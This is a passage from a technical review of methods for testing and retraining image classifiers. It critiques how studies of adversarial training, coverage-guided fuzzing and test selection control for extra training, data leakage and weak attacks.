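The evidence on validity also seems inconsistent. People judged that 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen images had kept their label, but only 82.7% of a sample of images that ResNet18 had misclassified. ResNet18 misclassified 53.29% of all images, so if 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all images should be invalid. A random sample of 300 would then contain about 28 invalid images, but people found only one. The two checks used different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

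Baresi and colleagues also retrained a network that labels every pixel of simulated driving scenes. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on generated scenes and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original ones. The gain on the original scenes is more interesting because those images didn't come from the generator, though it could come partly from the additional training.

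### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the same loop during training. For each small batch of training images, the algorithm attacks the current model, usually with PGD, to produce altered images that keep their original labels. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those images.

Mądry and colleagues express the aim in one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

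Here θ is the model's parameters, S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner part finds the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, and the outer part chooses the parameters that make this worst loss small on average. Suppose one set of parameters gives an image a loss of 0.1, rising to 3.0 under the worst change, and another gives 0.4, rising to 0.9. Adversarial training selects the second set because its worst loss is lower, whereas ordinary training selects the first, which has the lower loss on the unaltered image.

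Adversarial training differs from retraining mainly in that it searches for new tests after every adjustment to the model, so the tests never go out of date. A fixed set of generated tests exposes the weak points of the old model, and the retrained model may have others. An attack with ten steps needs ten gradient calculations before the one that updates the parameters, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks needed to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

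If the worst loss were small on every image, no permitted change to those images could fool the model. PGD only approximates the worst change. A weaker attack approximates it less well, and Mądry and colleagues note that training against single-step FGSM had known shortcomings. The protection also depends on which changes the developer includes in S, as Talluri's results under other norms showed.

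## What a fair test of retraining must control

Retraining on generated tests also gives a model extra training and extra data. To find out what the tests themselves contributed, researchers need to compare the retrained model with one that received the same amount of extra training and data, but no generated tests.

The uncontrolled gain is the retrained model's score minus the original model's. The controlled gain is the retrained model's score minus the control arm's. The control arm is a copy of the original model that gets the same amount of extra training and data but none of the generated tests. To measure the controlled gain, the tester scores the retrained model and the control arm on inputs made from seeds that neither trained on, by a different method from the one that generated the tests.

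The table gives invented accuracy figures for four models on 1,000 new foggy images.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 40% |
| Extra training on the original images | 46% |
| Extra training with randomly altered images added | 60% |
| Extra training with generated tests added | 63% |

Without a control, the gain from retraining is 23 points. The right control is the model in the third row, because it had as much extra data as the retrained model. Compared with that model, the gain is only 3 points. A comparison with the second row would show a gain of 17 points, but training on any altered images would have produced most of it.

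*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) retrained a network that labels the terrain in pictures of Mars, using images from four versions of a test generator called ORBIT. Retraining on images from three of the versions raised the median overlap between predicted and true regions by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. That was only 0.01 better than retraining on randomly generated images, so most of the gain did not depend on ORBIT's search for difficult images.

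### Extra training and extra data

A network can improve just because its training continues. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that averaging a network's parameters during training, or varying the training step size, can raise accuracy without any new data. The control is to continue training the original model on its original data with the same settings. Both models should process the same number of images, even if that takes a different number of passes through the data. If a developer adds 10,000 tests to 50,000 training images and trains for 40 passes, the control needs 48 passes.

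More data of any kind may also help. To check this, testers can add the same number of ordinary labelled images instead. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) did so by moving 1,000 images from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 85.24% and 85.72%, whereas it clearly improved after training on the paper's generated images. This control is useful, but it does not test whether simpler alterations would have worked as well as the generated images.

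Developers routinely rotate, crop or recolour training images at random, which is called data augmentation. Many generated tests are augmented images that a tool has searched for or selected. A fair test should therefore compare retraining on generated tests with retraining on an equal number of images made by applying the same kinds of alteration at random to the same seeds.

If the claim is only that a tool selects tests well, the control is a random selection from the same pool. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) reports its retraining results as the difference in accuracy from random selection. This is a demanding comparison. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), random selection sometimes found a larger share of a model's errors than any of the deliberate methods.

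### Shared seeds

Suppose a tool makes 100 altered versions of one photograph of a bus. If a developer trains the model on 90 of them and tests it on the other 10, the model may do well by memorizing that bus. This is data leakage, even though no image appears in both sets. To prevent it, the developer can divide the original photographs, or seeds, into training and test sets before generating anything, so that every version of a photograph stays in the same set.

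A random split of the generated images is good enough for some generators but not others. Rahman and Eisty attacked test images, used 90% of the results as a pool for retraining and held out a random 10% to evaluate it. An attack like FGSM normally makes one altered version of each image, so such a split also keeps the seeds apart. If a fuzzer made dozens of versions per seed, a random split would put versions of the same seed on both sides. Because Rahman and Eisty took their seeds from the test set, that set was no longer independent after retraining.

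### Weak attacks and weak starting models

A model may learn to resist a simple attack such as FGSM and still fail against a stronger one. A fair test runs a strong set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, against every finished model separately. A saved set of attacked images is a weaker test, because the attacker designed those images to fool the original model.

A poor starting model is also easy to improve. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran RobOT and the coverage-guided ADAPT on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Neither tool found any failing tests, even with 24 hours and twice the permitted change, though both find thousands on undefended networks. A fair test should therefore start from a well-trained model that already uses good augmentation, and from an adversarially trained one if the claim concerns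 attacks. A new defence against attacks also has to outperform adversarial training.

### Tests chosen because the model failed them

Many tools keep an altered image only if the original model misclassifies it. Even a good original model therefore scores close to zero on the images they keep.

Suppose two networks have the same design and training data but different random seeds. Each misclassifies 20 of 100 foggy images, and 10 of those images are the same for both. If a tester keeps only the 20 images the first network got wrong, the first network scores 0% on them and the second scores 50%. The second looks far more robust, though both get 80% of the foggy images right. Retraining also changes which errors a network makes, so a retrained network can score higher on the original network's failures without being more robust.

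A fair test must keep every valid altered image, including those the original model classified correctly. Rahman and Eisty's attacked test sets meet this condition, and their original models classified between 58% and 75% of the images correctly. Rahman and Eisty had adjusted the attacks by hand to bring accuracy into a suitable range, so these figures are weak evidence of how vulnerable the models were, but they leave room for accuracy to rise or fall after retraining.

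### Ten hazards in 30 papers

Ghamizi and colleagues collected 86 papers on testing machine learning models, published from 2018 to 2022, and examined the 30 that appeared in leading software-engineering venues. They checked each of these for ten hazards that could distort its results, and found that every one failed to deal properly with at least three.

| Hazard | How it can mislead | What they found |
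|---|---|---|
| Outdated models | Older models have more errors to fix | 7 of 30 papers used models already outdated at publication |
| No robust models | Undefended models are easy to fool and to improve | 22 tested only undefended models |
| No augmentation in the original training | Any added images may help | 12 of 14 papers that trained their own models used none or did not mention it |
| Poor training settings | A badly trained model leaves room for improvement | 12 of the same 14 did not tune the settings or did not mention it |
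| Unsuitable measures | Near-copies of one failure count as many | 16 of 30 |
| Data leakage | The model has trained on versions of its test images | 7 of 9 papers that retrained models |
| Weak evaluation | Stronger attacks might still succeed | None used the best methods, and 22 did not use even common ones |
| Extra training not controlled | Longer training alone may explain the gain | 7 of 9 |
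| No augmentation in retraining | Simple alterations might work as well | 6 of 9 used none, and 3 used only basic kinds |
| No comparison with adversarial training | A standard method might do better | All 8 papers to which it applied |

In 21 of the 30 papers, the researchers did not improve any property of a model, in most cases because they generated new inputs and judged them by measures such as coverage, without retraining anything. Guo and colleagues found a similar emphasis in their 2025 survey, where researchers most often evaluated coverage-guided test generation by its ability to detect errors.

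The other nine papers retrained models. Ghamizi and colleagues write that retraining improved accuracy on ordinary data in five of them and robustness to perturbations in four, but their summary table reverses these counts. None of the nine measured whether retraining on the generated inputs helped with data from a different source.

Seven of the nine evaluated the retrained model on the same seeds used to generate its retraining data. The other two set aside part of the test set for evaluation. None did what Ghamizi and colleagues consider ideal, which is to generate tests only from training images and keep the whole test set for evaluation.

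These counts show that the reported gains were poorly controlled, but they do not measure how large the gains would have been with proper controls. Ghamizi and colleagues investigated that question in their own fine-tuning experiments. The sample also leaves out machine learning conferences, where comparison with adversarial training may be more common.

### FuzzInsight: from 2.82% to 80.36%

*FuzzInsight* reports a very large gain from retraining. The researchers ran a fuzzer on four image classifiers, altering seed images with fog, rain, blur, brightness changes and similar effects. The fuzzer kept each image that a classifier got wrong, and the researchers retrained the classifiers on those images.

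| Dataset | Failures generated | Accuracy on fuzzed images before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 163,327 | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| House numbers | 261,509 | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| German traffic signs | 190,984 | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 923,289 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| Average | | 2.82% | 80.36% |

The starting scores are low because the fuzzer discarded every image that the original network got right. According to the paper, this low starting point explains the size of the gains. A driver would care how often each network misreads traffic signs in fog, which cannot be measured on a set containing only the original network's failures.

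The evaluation does avoid one common mistake. The researchers used seven coverage criteria to guide separate fuzzing runs. They retrained a network on the failures from one run and tested it on failures from the others, so it could not score well merely by memorising the exact images in its training data. (The paper mentions five remaining subsets, although seven criteria would leave six.)

All the runs drew their seeds from the same pool. On CIFAR-100 the pool contained 7,400 images, and the researchers' preferred method of choosing seeds used up to 99.4% of them. Two runs that each use 99.4% of a pool share at least 98.8% of it. On the traffic signs, where the figure was 83.1%, two runs would share at least 66.2%. The paper calls the subsets disjoint, but the seeds must overlap, so only the altered images could be disjoint. A network could train on a foggy version of a photograph and then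 be tested on a blurred version of the same one.

The runs also applied the same alterations. The paper concludes that the choice of criterion made little difference to the gains, which suggests that the runs produced similar sets of images. Testing across criteria is therefore much easier than testing on a kind of alteration the network has never seen.

The seeds were test images that the original network had classified correctly, and the researchers used the same test set to check whether retraining had harmed clean accuracy. They report an average drop of 0.37 points. On traffic signs, the paper gives the largest drop as 2.35 points in one place and about 3.1 in another. The true losses could be larger, because the retrained networks had been trained on altered, labelled versions of most of the test images, which would help them keep their right answers on the seeds.

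On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by over 3.6 points, or about 360 more test images classified correctly. Leaked seeds cannot explain this directly, because the original network already got all 7,400 seeds right, so the improvement must have come from the other 2,600 test images. The generated images may have caused this improvement, but extra training or ordinary augmentation might have produced it too. The researchers had set aside 10,000 validation images for CIFAR-100, and taking the seeds from those would have kept the test set independent.

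The paper's ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, varies only the coverage criteria and the methods of choosing seeds. It includes no comparison with extra training alone, or with the same fog and blur applied at random. One result could bear on leakage. Retraining with a method that used at most 10.3% of the CIFAR-100 seeds gained only about 24 points on fuzzed images, compared with 84 for the preferred method, and lowered clean accuracy by 42.77 points. The researchers plausibly attribute this to less varied training images, but runs that use fewer seeds may also share fewer of them, which would make the evaluation harder.

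The rise from 2.82% to 80.36% is good evidence that these networks can learn to classify many images they used to get wrong, including altered versions that were not in their retraining data. It is not evidence that coverage-guided fuzzing works better than random augmentation, or that the networks will do better on new photographs or in real fog. The paper is mainly about how to configure a fuzzer efficiently and describes retraining as a validation step, so these gaps matter less for its other findings.

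### Retesting on withheld failures

After fixing a bug, a programmer reruns the test that exposed it. Wang and colleagues (not the team behind RobOT) argue that this check means little for a retrained network, because the network may have memorised the answer. They recommend retesting on other inputs that the original model got wrong and that were not used in retraining. This deals with memorisation, but if the new collection contains only failures, the original model's accuracy on it is still zero by definition.

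They properly separated the seeds by generating retraining tests from training images and measuring robustness on 20,000 FGSM and PGD images made from the test set. They used four combinations of network and dataset, and retrained each network for up to 40 passes on its original data plus 1,000 to 20,000 selected tests. Every selection method had the same pool, the same number of tests and the same retraining program.

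Their own tool, CLOVER, prioritises tests where the model makes the same mistake on similar images. It makes slightly changed copies of a test and averages the probability that the model gives, on each copy, to the wrong label it predicted for the original. If three copies get probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the score is 0.57. A high score suggests that the model makes the error on many similar images, not just one.

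They compared CLOVER and three older selection methods with random selection in 84 settings.

| Selection method | Settings in which it beat random selection |
|---|---|
| CLOVER | 84 |
| RobOT, sampling across the range of loss scores | 39 |
| RobOT, taking the highest and lowest scores | 12 |
| DeepGini | 0 |

In one CIFAR-10 setting, retraining on 10,000 tests selected by CLOVER raised accuracy on the attacked images by 62.49 points, while retraining on 10,000 randomly selected tests raised it by 51.66. CLOVER's selection therefore added 10.83 points, and the rest of the gain came simply from retraining on attacked images. Reporting the 62.49 points without the random comparison would greatly overstate what the selection method contributed.

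Part of CLOVER's advantage may depend on how similar the retraining tests are to the evaluation tests. When both came from FGSM and PGD, CLOVER beat random selection by 7.17 points on average. The advantage was 4.93 points when the retraining tests came from ADAPT and 4.73 when they came from RobOT. The three pools of retraining tests also differed in other ways, but CLOVER had a clear advantage with all of them.

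Unlike *FuzzInsight*, this design controls for shared seeds and for the amount of training and data. But the comparison with random selection measures only the value of choosing tests well, not the value of adding attacked images at all. The models were also scored on the same fixed set of images before and after retraining, so the evaluation did not include new attacks generated against the retrained models.

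None of the retrained models had defences before retraining. Wang and colleagues generated tests for adversarially trained networks but did not retrain the networks on them. The seeds for those tests came from the test set, so retraining would have leaked test data into training.

### A short protocol

A reader can use these steps to plan an experiment or to check a published one:

1. Divide the original images first. Generate retraining tests only from training images, and keep the test set for evaluation.
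2. Start from a well-trained model that already uses augmentation. If the claim is about attacks, include an adversarially trained model.
3. Train at least three copies for the same number of updates: one with the generated tests, one with the same number of randomly altered images, and one with only the original data. For claims about attacks, add a copy that gets standard adversarial training.
4. Make the evaluation images from untouched seeds, with at least one method that played no part in retraining. Have people check a sample of the labels, and keep the images that the original model gets right.
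5. If the claim is about attacks, attack each finished model separately with strong methods.
6. Report every copy's clean accuracy and its score on the altered images, repeat the training with several random seeds, and give a confidence interval for the controlled gain. With 1,000 evaluation images, a 3-point difference between 60% and 63% has a margin of about 4 points either way if the two scores are treated as separate samples, so it could easily be chance.

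## Controlled experiments on image models

In several studies, researchers retrained image models with and without the tests or selection rule they were evaluating. After reviewing ten hazards, Ghamizi and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, which examined whether the scores that testing tools use to select tests lead to better models after retraining.

### Six networks and four selection scores

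Ghamizi and colleagues used six published CIFAR-10 networks. One had no defences, and its accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The other five came from research on robust training and had accuracies between 49.3% and 66.6% under the same attack.

Copies of each network were fine-tuned for 40 more passes. Ordinary fine-tuning used no attacked images, while adversarial fine-tuning added versions of the photographs altered by ten steps of PGD.

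The control arm used the full training set. The guided arms used half of it, plus images selected from the other half using one of four scores: neuron coverage, the density version of surprise, DeepGini or RobOT's first-order loss. Another arm replaced the other half with ordinary augmentation, such as colour and geometric changes. Ghamizi and colleagues then tested the resulting models on 1,000 unaltered test images, on AutoAttack versions of those images, and on 1,000 images with common corruptions.

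The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, after adversarial fine-tuning. The defended networks carry the names of the researchers who published them.

| Network | Before | Unguided | Neuron coverage | Surprise | DeepGini | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 36.6 | 23.8 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| Engstrom | 49.3 | 54.2 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Carmon | 59.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
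| Rebuffi | 66.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 44.0 | 48.8 |
| Gowal70 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 5.1 |
| Gowal28 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

Coverage-guided retraining raised the undefended network's robust accuracy from 0 to 23.8%, but the control, a copy retrained without coverage guidance, reached 36.6%. The guided network therefore ended 12.8 points below the control, although its gain would have looked like a success without that comparison.

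The result would have looked even better under a weaker attack. Under single-step FGSM, the coverage-guided copy scored 67.9%, up from 30.5% before fine-tuning. A study that used only FGSM and had no control arm could have reported a 37.4-point gain.

After unguided adversarial fine-tuning, the formerly undefended network scored 68.9% under FGSM but 85.0% under PGD, close to its clean accuracy of 86.5%. These scores look wrong because PGD is the stronger attack and should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM. Either the network's gradients had become misleading or the PGD test was faulty, so the AutoAttack scores are more reliable.

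### What the attacked images contributed

The same experiments provide good evidence that training on attacked images improves robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the undefended network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 36.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning, with the same number of passes but no attacked images, raised it only to 2.2%. Training on attacked images therefore added 34.4 points. AutoAttack includes methods not used in training, so the network had learned to withstand more than PGD. However, clean accuracy was lower after adversarial fine-tuning (86.5%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (94.6%), and the protection applies only to the kind and size of change used in training.

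Adversarial fine-tuning improved accuracy on corrupted images only slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning, the control. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the undefended network's accuracy on these images from 57.5% to 70.4%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 71.0%, so using attacked images added only 0.6 points. Mixing a smaller share of attacked images into ordinary fine-tuning worked better, raising accuracy to 73.9%.

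### Where the conclusion is too strong

In Ghamizi and colleagues' table, unguided adversarial training gave better robustness than guided training in 22 of 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. They conclude that it was always best, but the table has two exceptions. The Gowal28 network did better with surprise (63.9% against 62.2%), and Gowal70 did better with DeepGini (66.2% against 64.8%). Chance could explain these leads, which amount to 17 and 14 images out of 1,000.

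Two of those 22 provide little evidence about selection because the training itself evidently failed. With first-order loss, the undefended network and Gowal70 ended with clean accuracies of 9.2% and 11.3%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give.

Most of the defended networks did best without fine-tuning. Unguided adversarial fine-tuning lowered the robust accuracy of four of the five, including Rebuffi's by 12.1 points. Only Engstrom, the weakest of them, clearly gained. Rebuffi and Carmon were originally trained with additional unlabelled photographs, which the fine-tuning did not use, and this may be why it did harm. The smaller drops are uncertain, partly because the scores before fine-tuning seem to come from all 10,000 test images. The paper gives Carmon's as 59.53%, which is impossible with only 1,000 images.

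Guided selection did better on corrupted images. After adversarial fine-tuning, a guided copy had the highest score for three of the six networks. Rebuffi scored 76.9% when neuron coverage guided the selection, compared with 71.6% without guidance and 72.6% before fine-tuning. But for Gowal28, the guided copy classified only one more image correctly than the copy trained with ordinary augmentation.

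After ordinary fine-tuning, no guided copy of any network had the highest accuracy on unaltered images. On corrupted images, a guided copy tied for first once, and none ranked first alone. This supports the paper's other conclusion, that extra training and simple augmentation were enough to get the best results on both kinds of images.

The arms may also have differed in how much data they received. The paper describes the guided arms as replacing half of the training set with a selected tenth of that half. That would leave 27,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, although the paper also states that all arms trained on the same amount of different data. One result suggests that the guided arms had less. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full set cut Carmon's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 6.6%, whereas the coverage-guided copy kept 57.2%. A network that trains on fewer images makes fewer adjustments,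 so it would stay closer to where it started. If so, part of the guided copies' deficit after adversarial fine-tuning may come from a shortage of data rather than poor selection.

Guided fine-tuning usually did worse than unguided fine-tuning on the full set. But no arm selected its images at random, so the experiment can't show whether the images selected by score were better or worse than a random selection would have been.

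The retraining experiments also left out the score that had looked most promising, the distance version of surprise, though they included the density version. In a separate test, Ghamizi and colleagues divided the test images into 40 random groups and checked whether each score could identify the groups with the most errors. On attacked images, the distance version's correlation with accuracy was between −0.94 and −0.96 for all five defended networks, so groups with higher surprise had more errors. Higher neuron coverage went with fewer errors, whereas a tester wants a score that rises with errors. For Gowal28, lowering the coverage threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reversed the correlation between coverage and accuracy, from +0.79 to −0.69. No score reliably identified errors on corrupted images.

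### How much leaked seeds add

Ghamizi and colleagues also repeated the adversarial fine-tuning on four networks but, contrary to one of their own rules, evaluated each network on the same seeds that had supplied its retraining images. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the coverage-guided copies.

| Network | Before | Separate seeds | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
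| Engstrom | 49.3% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 57.0% | 87.4% |

Three of the four networks lost robustness in the fair evaluation but appeared to gain it when the seeds leaked. Carmon lost 9.1 points in the fair evaluation and appeared to gain 3.2 with leakage. The effect was largest for Gowal28, which reached 96.2% when DeepGini selected the images, compared with 57.6% on separate seeds. Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.0% to 95.2% for the coverage-guided Carmon copy. Most of the retraining papers in the earlier review had this leakage, so the gains they reported could be inaccurate or even be losses.

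### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Many testing tools seek high coverage on the assumption that a well-covered network will become robust. Dong and colleagues tested this assumption by training 25 networks, of 14 designs, on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it once per method with the successful attacks added to its data, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. They calculated 25 measures, including eight coverage criteria, and used more than 6,100 hours of processor time.

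They mainly used Kendall's rank correlation to measure association. It is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of −0.2, for example, means the measures agree on 40% of pairs and disagree on 60%.

Neuron coverage correlated at −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an image must change before the network's answer can change, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Only one criterion, which counts neurons whose output rises above its range in training, correlated positively with CLEVER, but the correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

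The results for retraining were similar. Dong and colleagues found no positive correlation, for any coverage criterion, between how much the new tests raised coverage and how much the network's robustness changed after retraining. On CIFAR-10, how well the retrained network preserved the original's correct answers was a better sign of improved robustness than the increase in coverage.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness measures are themselves proxies, which is a serious weakness of the study. The measures are the CLEVER estimate and a Lipschitz limit, which is hard to compare between networks. Neither is a direct test of accuracy under a strong attack. A coverage criterion could therefore fail to predict these measures and still predict how a network behaves under attack.

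The study also had only 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for CIFAR-10, too few to detect correlations much weaker than about 0.2. The new tests came from ordinary attacks, which raised coverage only as a side effect, so the experiment does not directly test tools designed to increase coverage.

### Attacks that seek coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied that gap in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that favors altered images which spread activity evenly across a layer's neurons. By varying the term's weight, they could raise coverage by different amounts and see what else changed.

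They generated 2,095 sets of 100 images each, for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. For every combination of network, attack and coverage threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded. Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, both for the same small digit classifier, and 33 were negative.

Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images, according to automatic measures of realism. Higher coverage often pushed the networks' predictions towards a few classes, so a test set could cover more neurons while producing a narrower range of predictions.

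On average, 65% of attacks succeeded when the coverage term had no weight, and 35% when it had the most. Part of this drop may have little to do with coverage, because optimizing an attack for two goals usually makes it worse at each. A developer choosing a tool would face the same tradeoff, so that objection matters less to them. Harel-Canada and colleagues claimed only that raising coverage is a poor goal for a test generator, not that coverage is useless. They studied how well the tests found errors, and did not retrain any networks on the tests.

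### Retraining with and without a coverage condition

The most direct test of coverage as a guide is to collect one network's failures and separate those that raise coverage from those that don't. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, as part of a replication of a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues. They used images of digits and house numbers, CIFAR-10, and satellite images.

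Yang and colleagues used the fuzzer DeepHunter to alter training images with changes such as rotation, blurring and brightening, and kept the images that the network then misclassified. They retrained the network on misclassified images that had increased coverage by activating new neurons, and separately on those that had not. Both groups came from the same generator and contained only misclassified images, so the comparison isolates the effect of coverage better than most.

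They compared the resulting networks on 11 measures, including the share of attacked images misclassified and the network's confidence in its wrong answers. None of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.079, which means that if coverage made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. Coverage may still have a small benefit, since a non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal, but the results show no clear advantage that would justify the effort of measuring it. Retraining on generated tests, whether from DeepHunter or from gradient attacks, also lowered clean accuracy.

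Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, ran a similar comparison on a harder task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They trained a detector on about 10,000 images and reserved another 5,000 for generating tests. An altered image counted as a failure if the detector's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original (30% in a stricter version). They retrained some detectors on all such failures and others only on failures that also raised coverage.

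The score was mean average precision, which penalizes both missed people and false detections. The table shows the average relative improvement over the original detector. "Attacked" refers to images altered by an attack designed for object detectors.

| Retraining images | Coverage condition | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | Yes | 26.3% | 60.3% | 36.7% |
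| Natural alterations | No | 25.9% | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Attacked images | Yes | 26.4% | 63.5% | 35.9% |
| Attacked images | No | 27.2% | 67.2% | 36.4% |

Requiring higher coverage brought no visible benefit. The averages were slightly higher without this requirement in five of the six comparisons on attacked, corrupted and unaltered images. These differences are not reliable, because two detectors trained on natural alterations without the requirement improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on attacked images, even though they differed only in how severe a failure had to be to qualify. The coverage requirement also reduces the number of failures that qualify, so the detectors trained with it may have received fewer extra images.

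The 26% improvement on unaltered photographs suggests that much of the gain came from something other than the generated tests. When the researchers found a failure, they added both the altered image and its original to the training data, so the detectors were also retrained on new, unaltered photographs of crowds. The researchers did not retrain any detectors on the new photographs alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of those photographs from that of the generated tests.

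Extra photographs probably don't explain all of the improvement. The original detector scored 43.45% on unaltered images and 28.71% on attacked ones, so it kept about 66% of its score under attack. After retraining on natural alterations without the coverage condition, it scored roughly 54.7% and 46.9%, keeping about 86%. But Pavlitskaya and colleagues had prepared the attacked images in advance, and an attack aimed at the retrained detector might do more damage.

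### Selecting by uncertainty instead

Selecting retraining inputs by uncertainty has worked better than selecting them by coverage. Durán (2023), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared five selection scores with random order on five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. The networks were small, with four to nine layers. Durán made adversarial versions of a small share of the training images, added them to the originals, and sorted the combined set by each score. Durán then trained networks on the top of each list, increasing the portion used in 20 steps from a small part to the whole list.

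Pairing three retraining methods with five image collections gave 15 comparisons. Each test set was half unaltered images and half attacked versions of the same images. The table gives averages of the best accuracy in each comparison.

| Order of the retraining images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 78.5% |
| Neuron coverage | 84.3% |
| Random | 84.6% |
| Surprise, density version | 84.6% |
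| Surprise, distance version | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 84.9% |
| DeepGini | 85.0% |

Entropy, like DeepGini, is an uncertainty score that is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes. Sorting by one or the other gave the best accuracy, or came within 0.1 points of it, in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Sorting by entropy gave higher accuracy than random order in 14. The advantage seems real but small. Retraining in random order raised accuracy by 6.1 points on average, and sorting by entropy added another 0.3.

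The results also varied between datasets. On traffic signs, ordering by entropy beat random order by 2.1 points when the network started from its original parameters and trained on the combined data. On CIFAR-10, neither uncertainty score did best in any of the three comparisons, and random order did best in one. With about 12,000 test images in that collection, differences of around a point could be due to chance.

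Sometimes the larger benefit was needing less data. When networks learned handwritten digits from scratch, those that used entropy reached their best accuracy with 11,200 images, while those that used random order needed 53,200. The same method again showed no such benefit on CIFAR-10. Uncertainty is also quick to calculate. Scoring the CIFAR-10 images took 27 seconds with entropy and almost seven hours with neuron coverage.

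These figures probably overstate how well every method works. Durán chose the best of the 20 steps by looking at the test results, which favours whichever network happened to do well on that test set. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version of it, and Carlini-Wagner, and the same attacks generated the retraining images. Durán did not use AutoAttack or include a control trained for longer on unaltered images alone.

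In the CLOVER experiments, by contrast, DeepGini never beat random selection, perhaps because the experiments were designed differently. Every method in the CLOVER experiments chose a fixed number of images from a pool of generated tests. Durán's lists also contained original photographs for two of the three retraining methods, and each score could be used with whatever number of images worked best for it. Selecting uncertain images can therefore sometimes save effort, but developers should compare it with random selection on their own data.

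### Does training on one corruption help with others?

Robustness gained through retraining is most useful if it extends to changes that were missing from the retraining data. Taori and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on a few ImageNet-C corruptions at a time, at randomly chosen severities. The networks became robust mainly to the corruptions they had trained on. In *VITA* (2022), networks trained on one mild corruption showed the same pattern, doing extremely well on similar corruptions and very poorly on some of the others.

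Related corruptions are the main exception. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), fine-tuning on blur from a shaking camera helps with blur from poor focus, and vice versa. Robustness to one kind of noise also tends to come with robustness to other kinds. More generally, robustness seems to carry over between corruptions that disturb an image's fine detail.

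Researchers choosing held-out tests should consider how closely they resemble the training data. *BIRD* (2025), a study of passing robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the main ImageNet-C corruptions and tests the second on the four additional types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied. Two of these are speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and the training data already contains three other kinds of noise and four other blurs. A good score on these two would show that robustness extends to similar corruptions, which is useful but easier than extending to new kinds. Leaving every kind of blur out of training would make the test harder.

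Training on a broader range of noise can also improve robustness to other kinds of corruption. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) reports that networks trained on combinations of random noise, with its size measured by several different norms, improved on most corruption types other than noise, though less than on noise itself. This training did not involve searching for the model's weaknesses, so random noise of this kind is a sensible control for any tool that does search for them.

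Adversarial training has had mixed effects on accuracy on corrupted images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training could strongly reduce it, especially on images with fog or altered contrast. Taori and colleagues saw a similar drop for contrast. Two earlier studies had found improvements, one of them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments, the five defended networks scored 69% to 73% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.5% for the undefended one. But ordinary fine-tuning raised the undefended network's score to 70.4%, so the comparison is weak evidence that adversarial training caused the improvement.

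Yang and colleagues found the same problem with DeepHunter's tests in their replication. Networks trained against FGSM and PGD did worse on these tests than the original networks. Adversarial training protected the networks no better when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels, so the result does not seem to be due to the tool's rotations and blurs, which gradient attacks cannot produce. Retraining on DeepHunter's tests also did not fix the errors that gradient attacks exposed.

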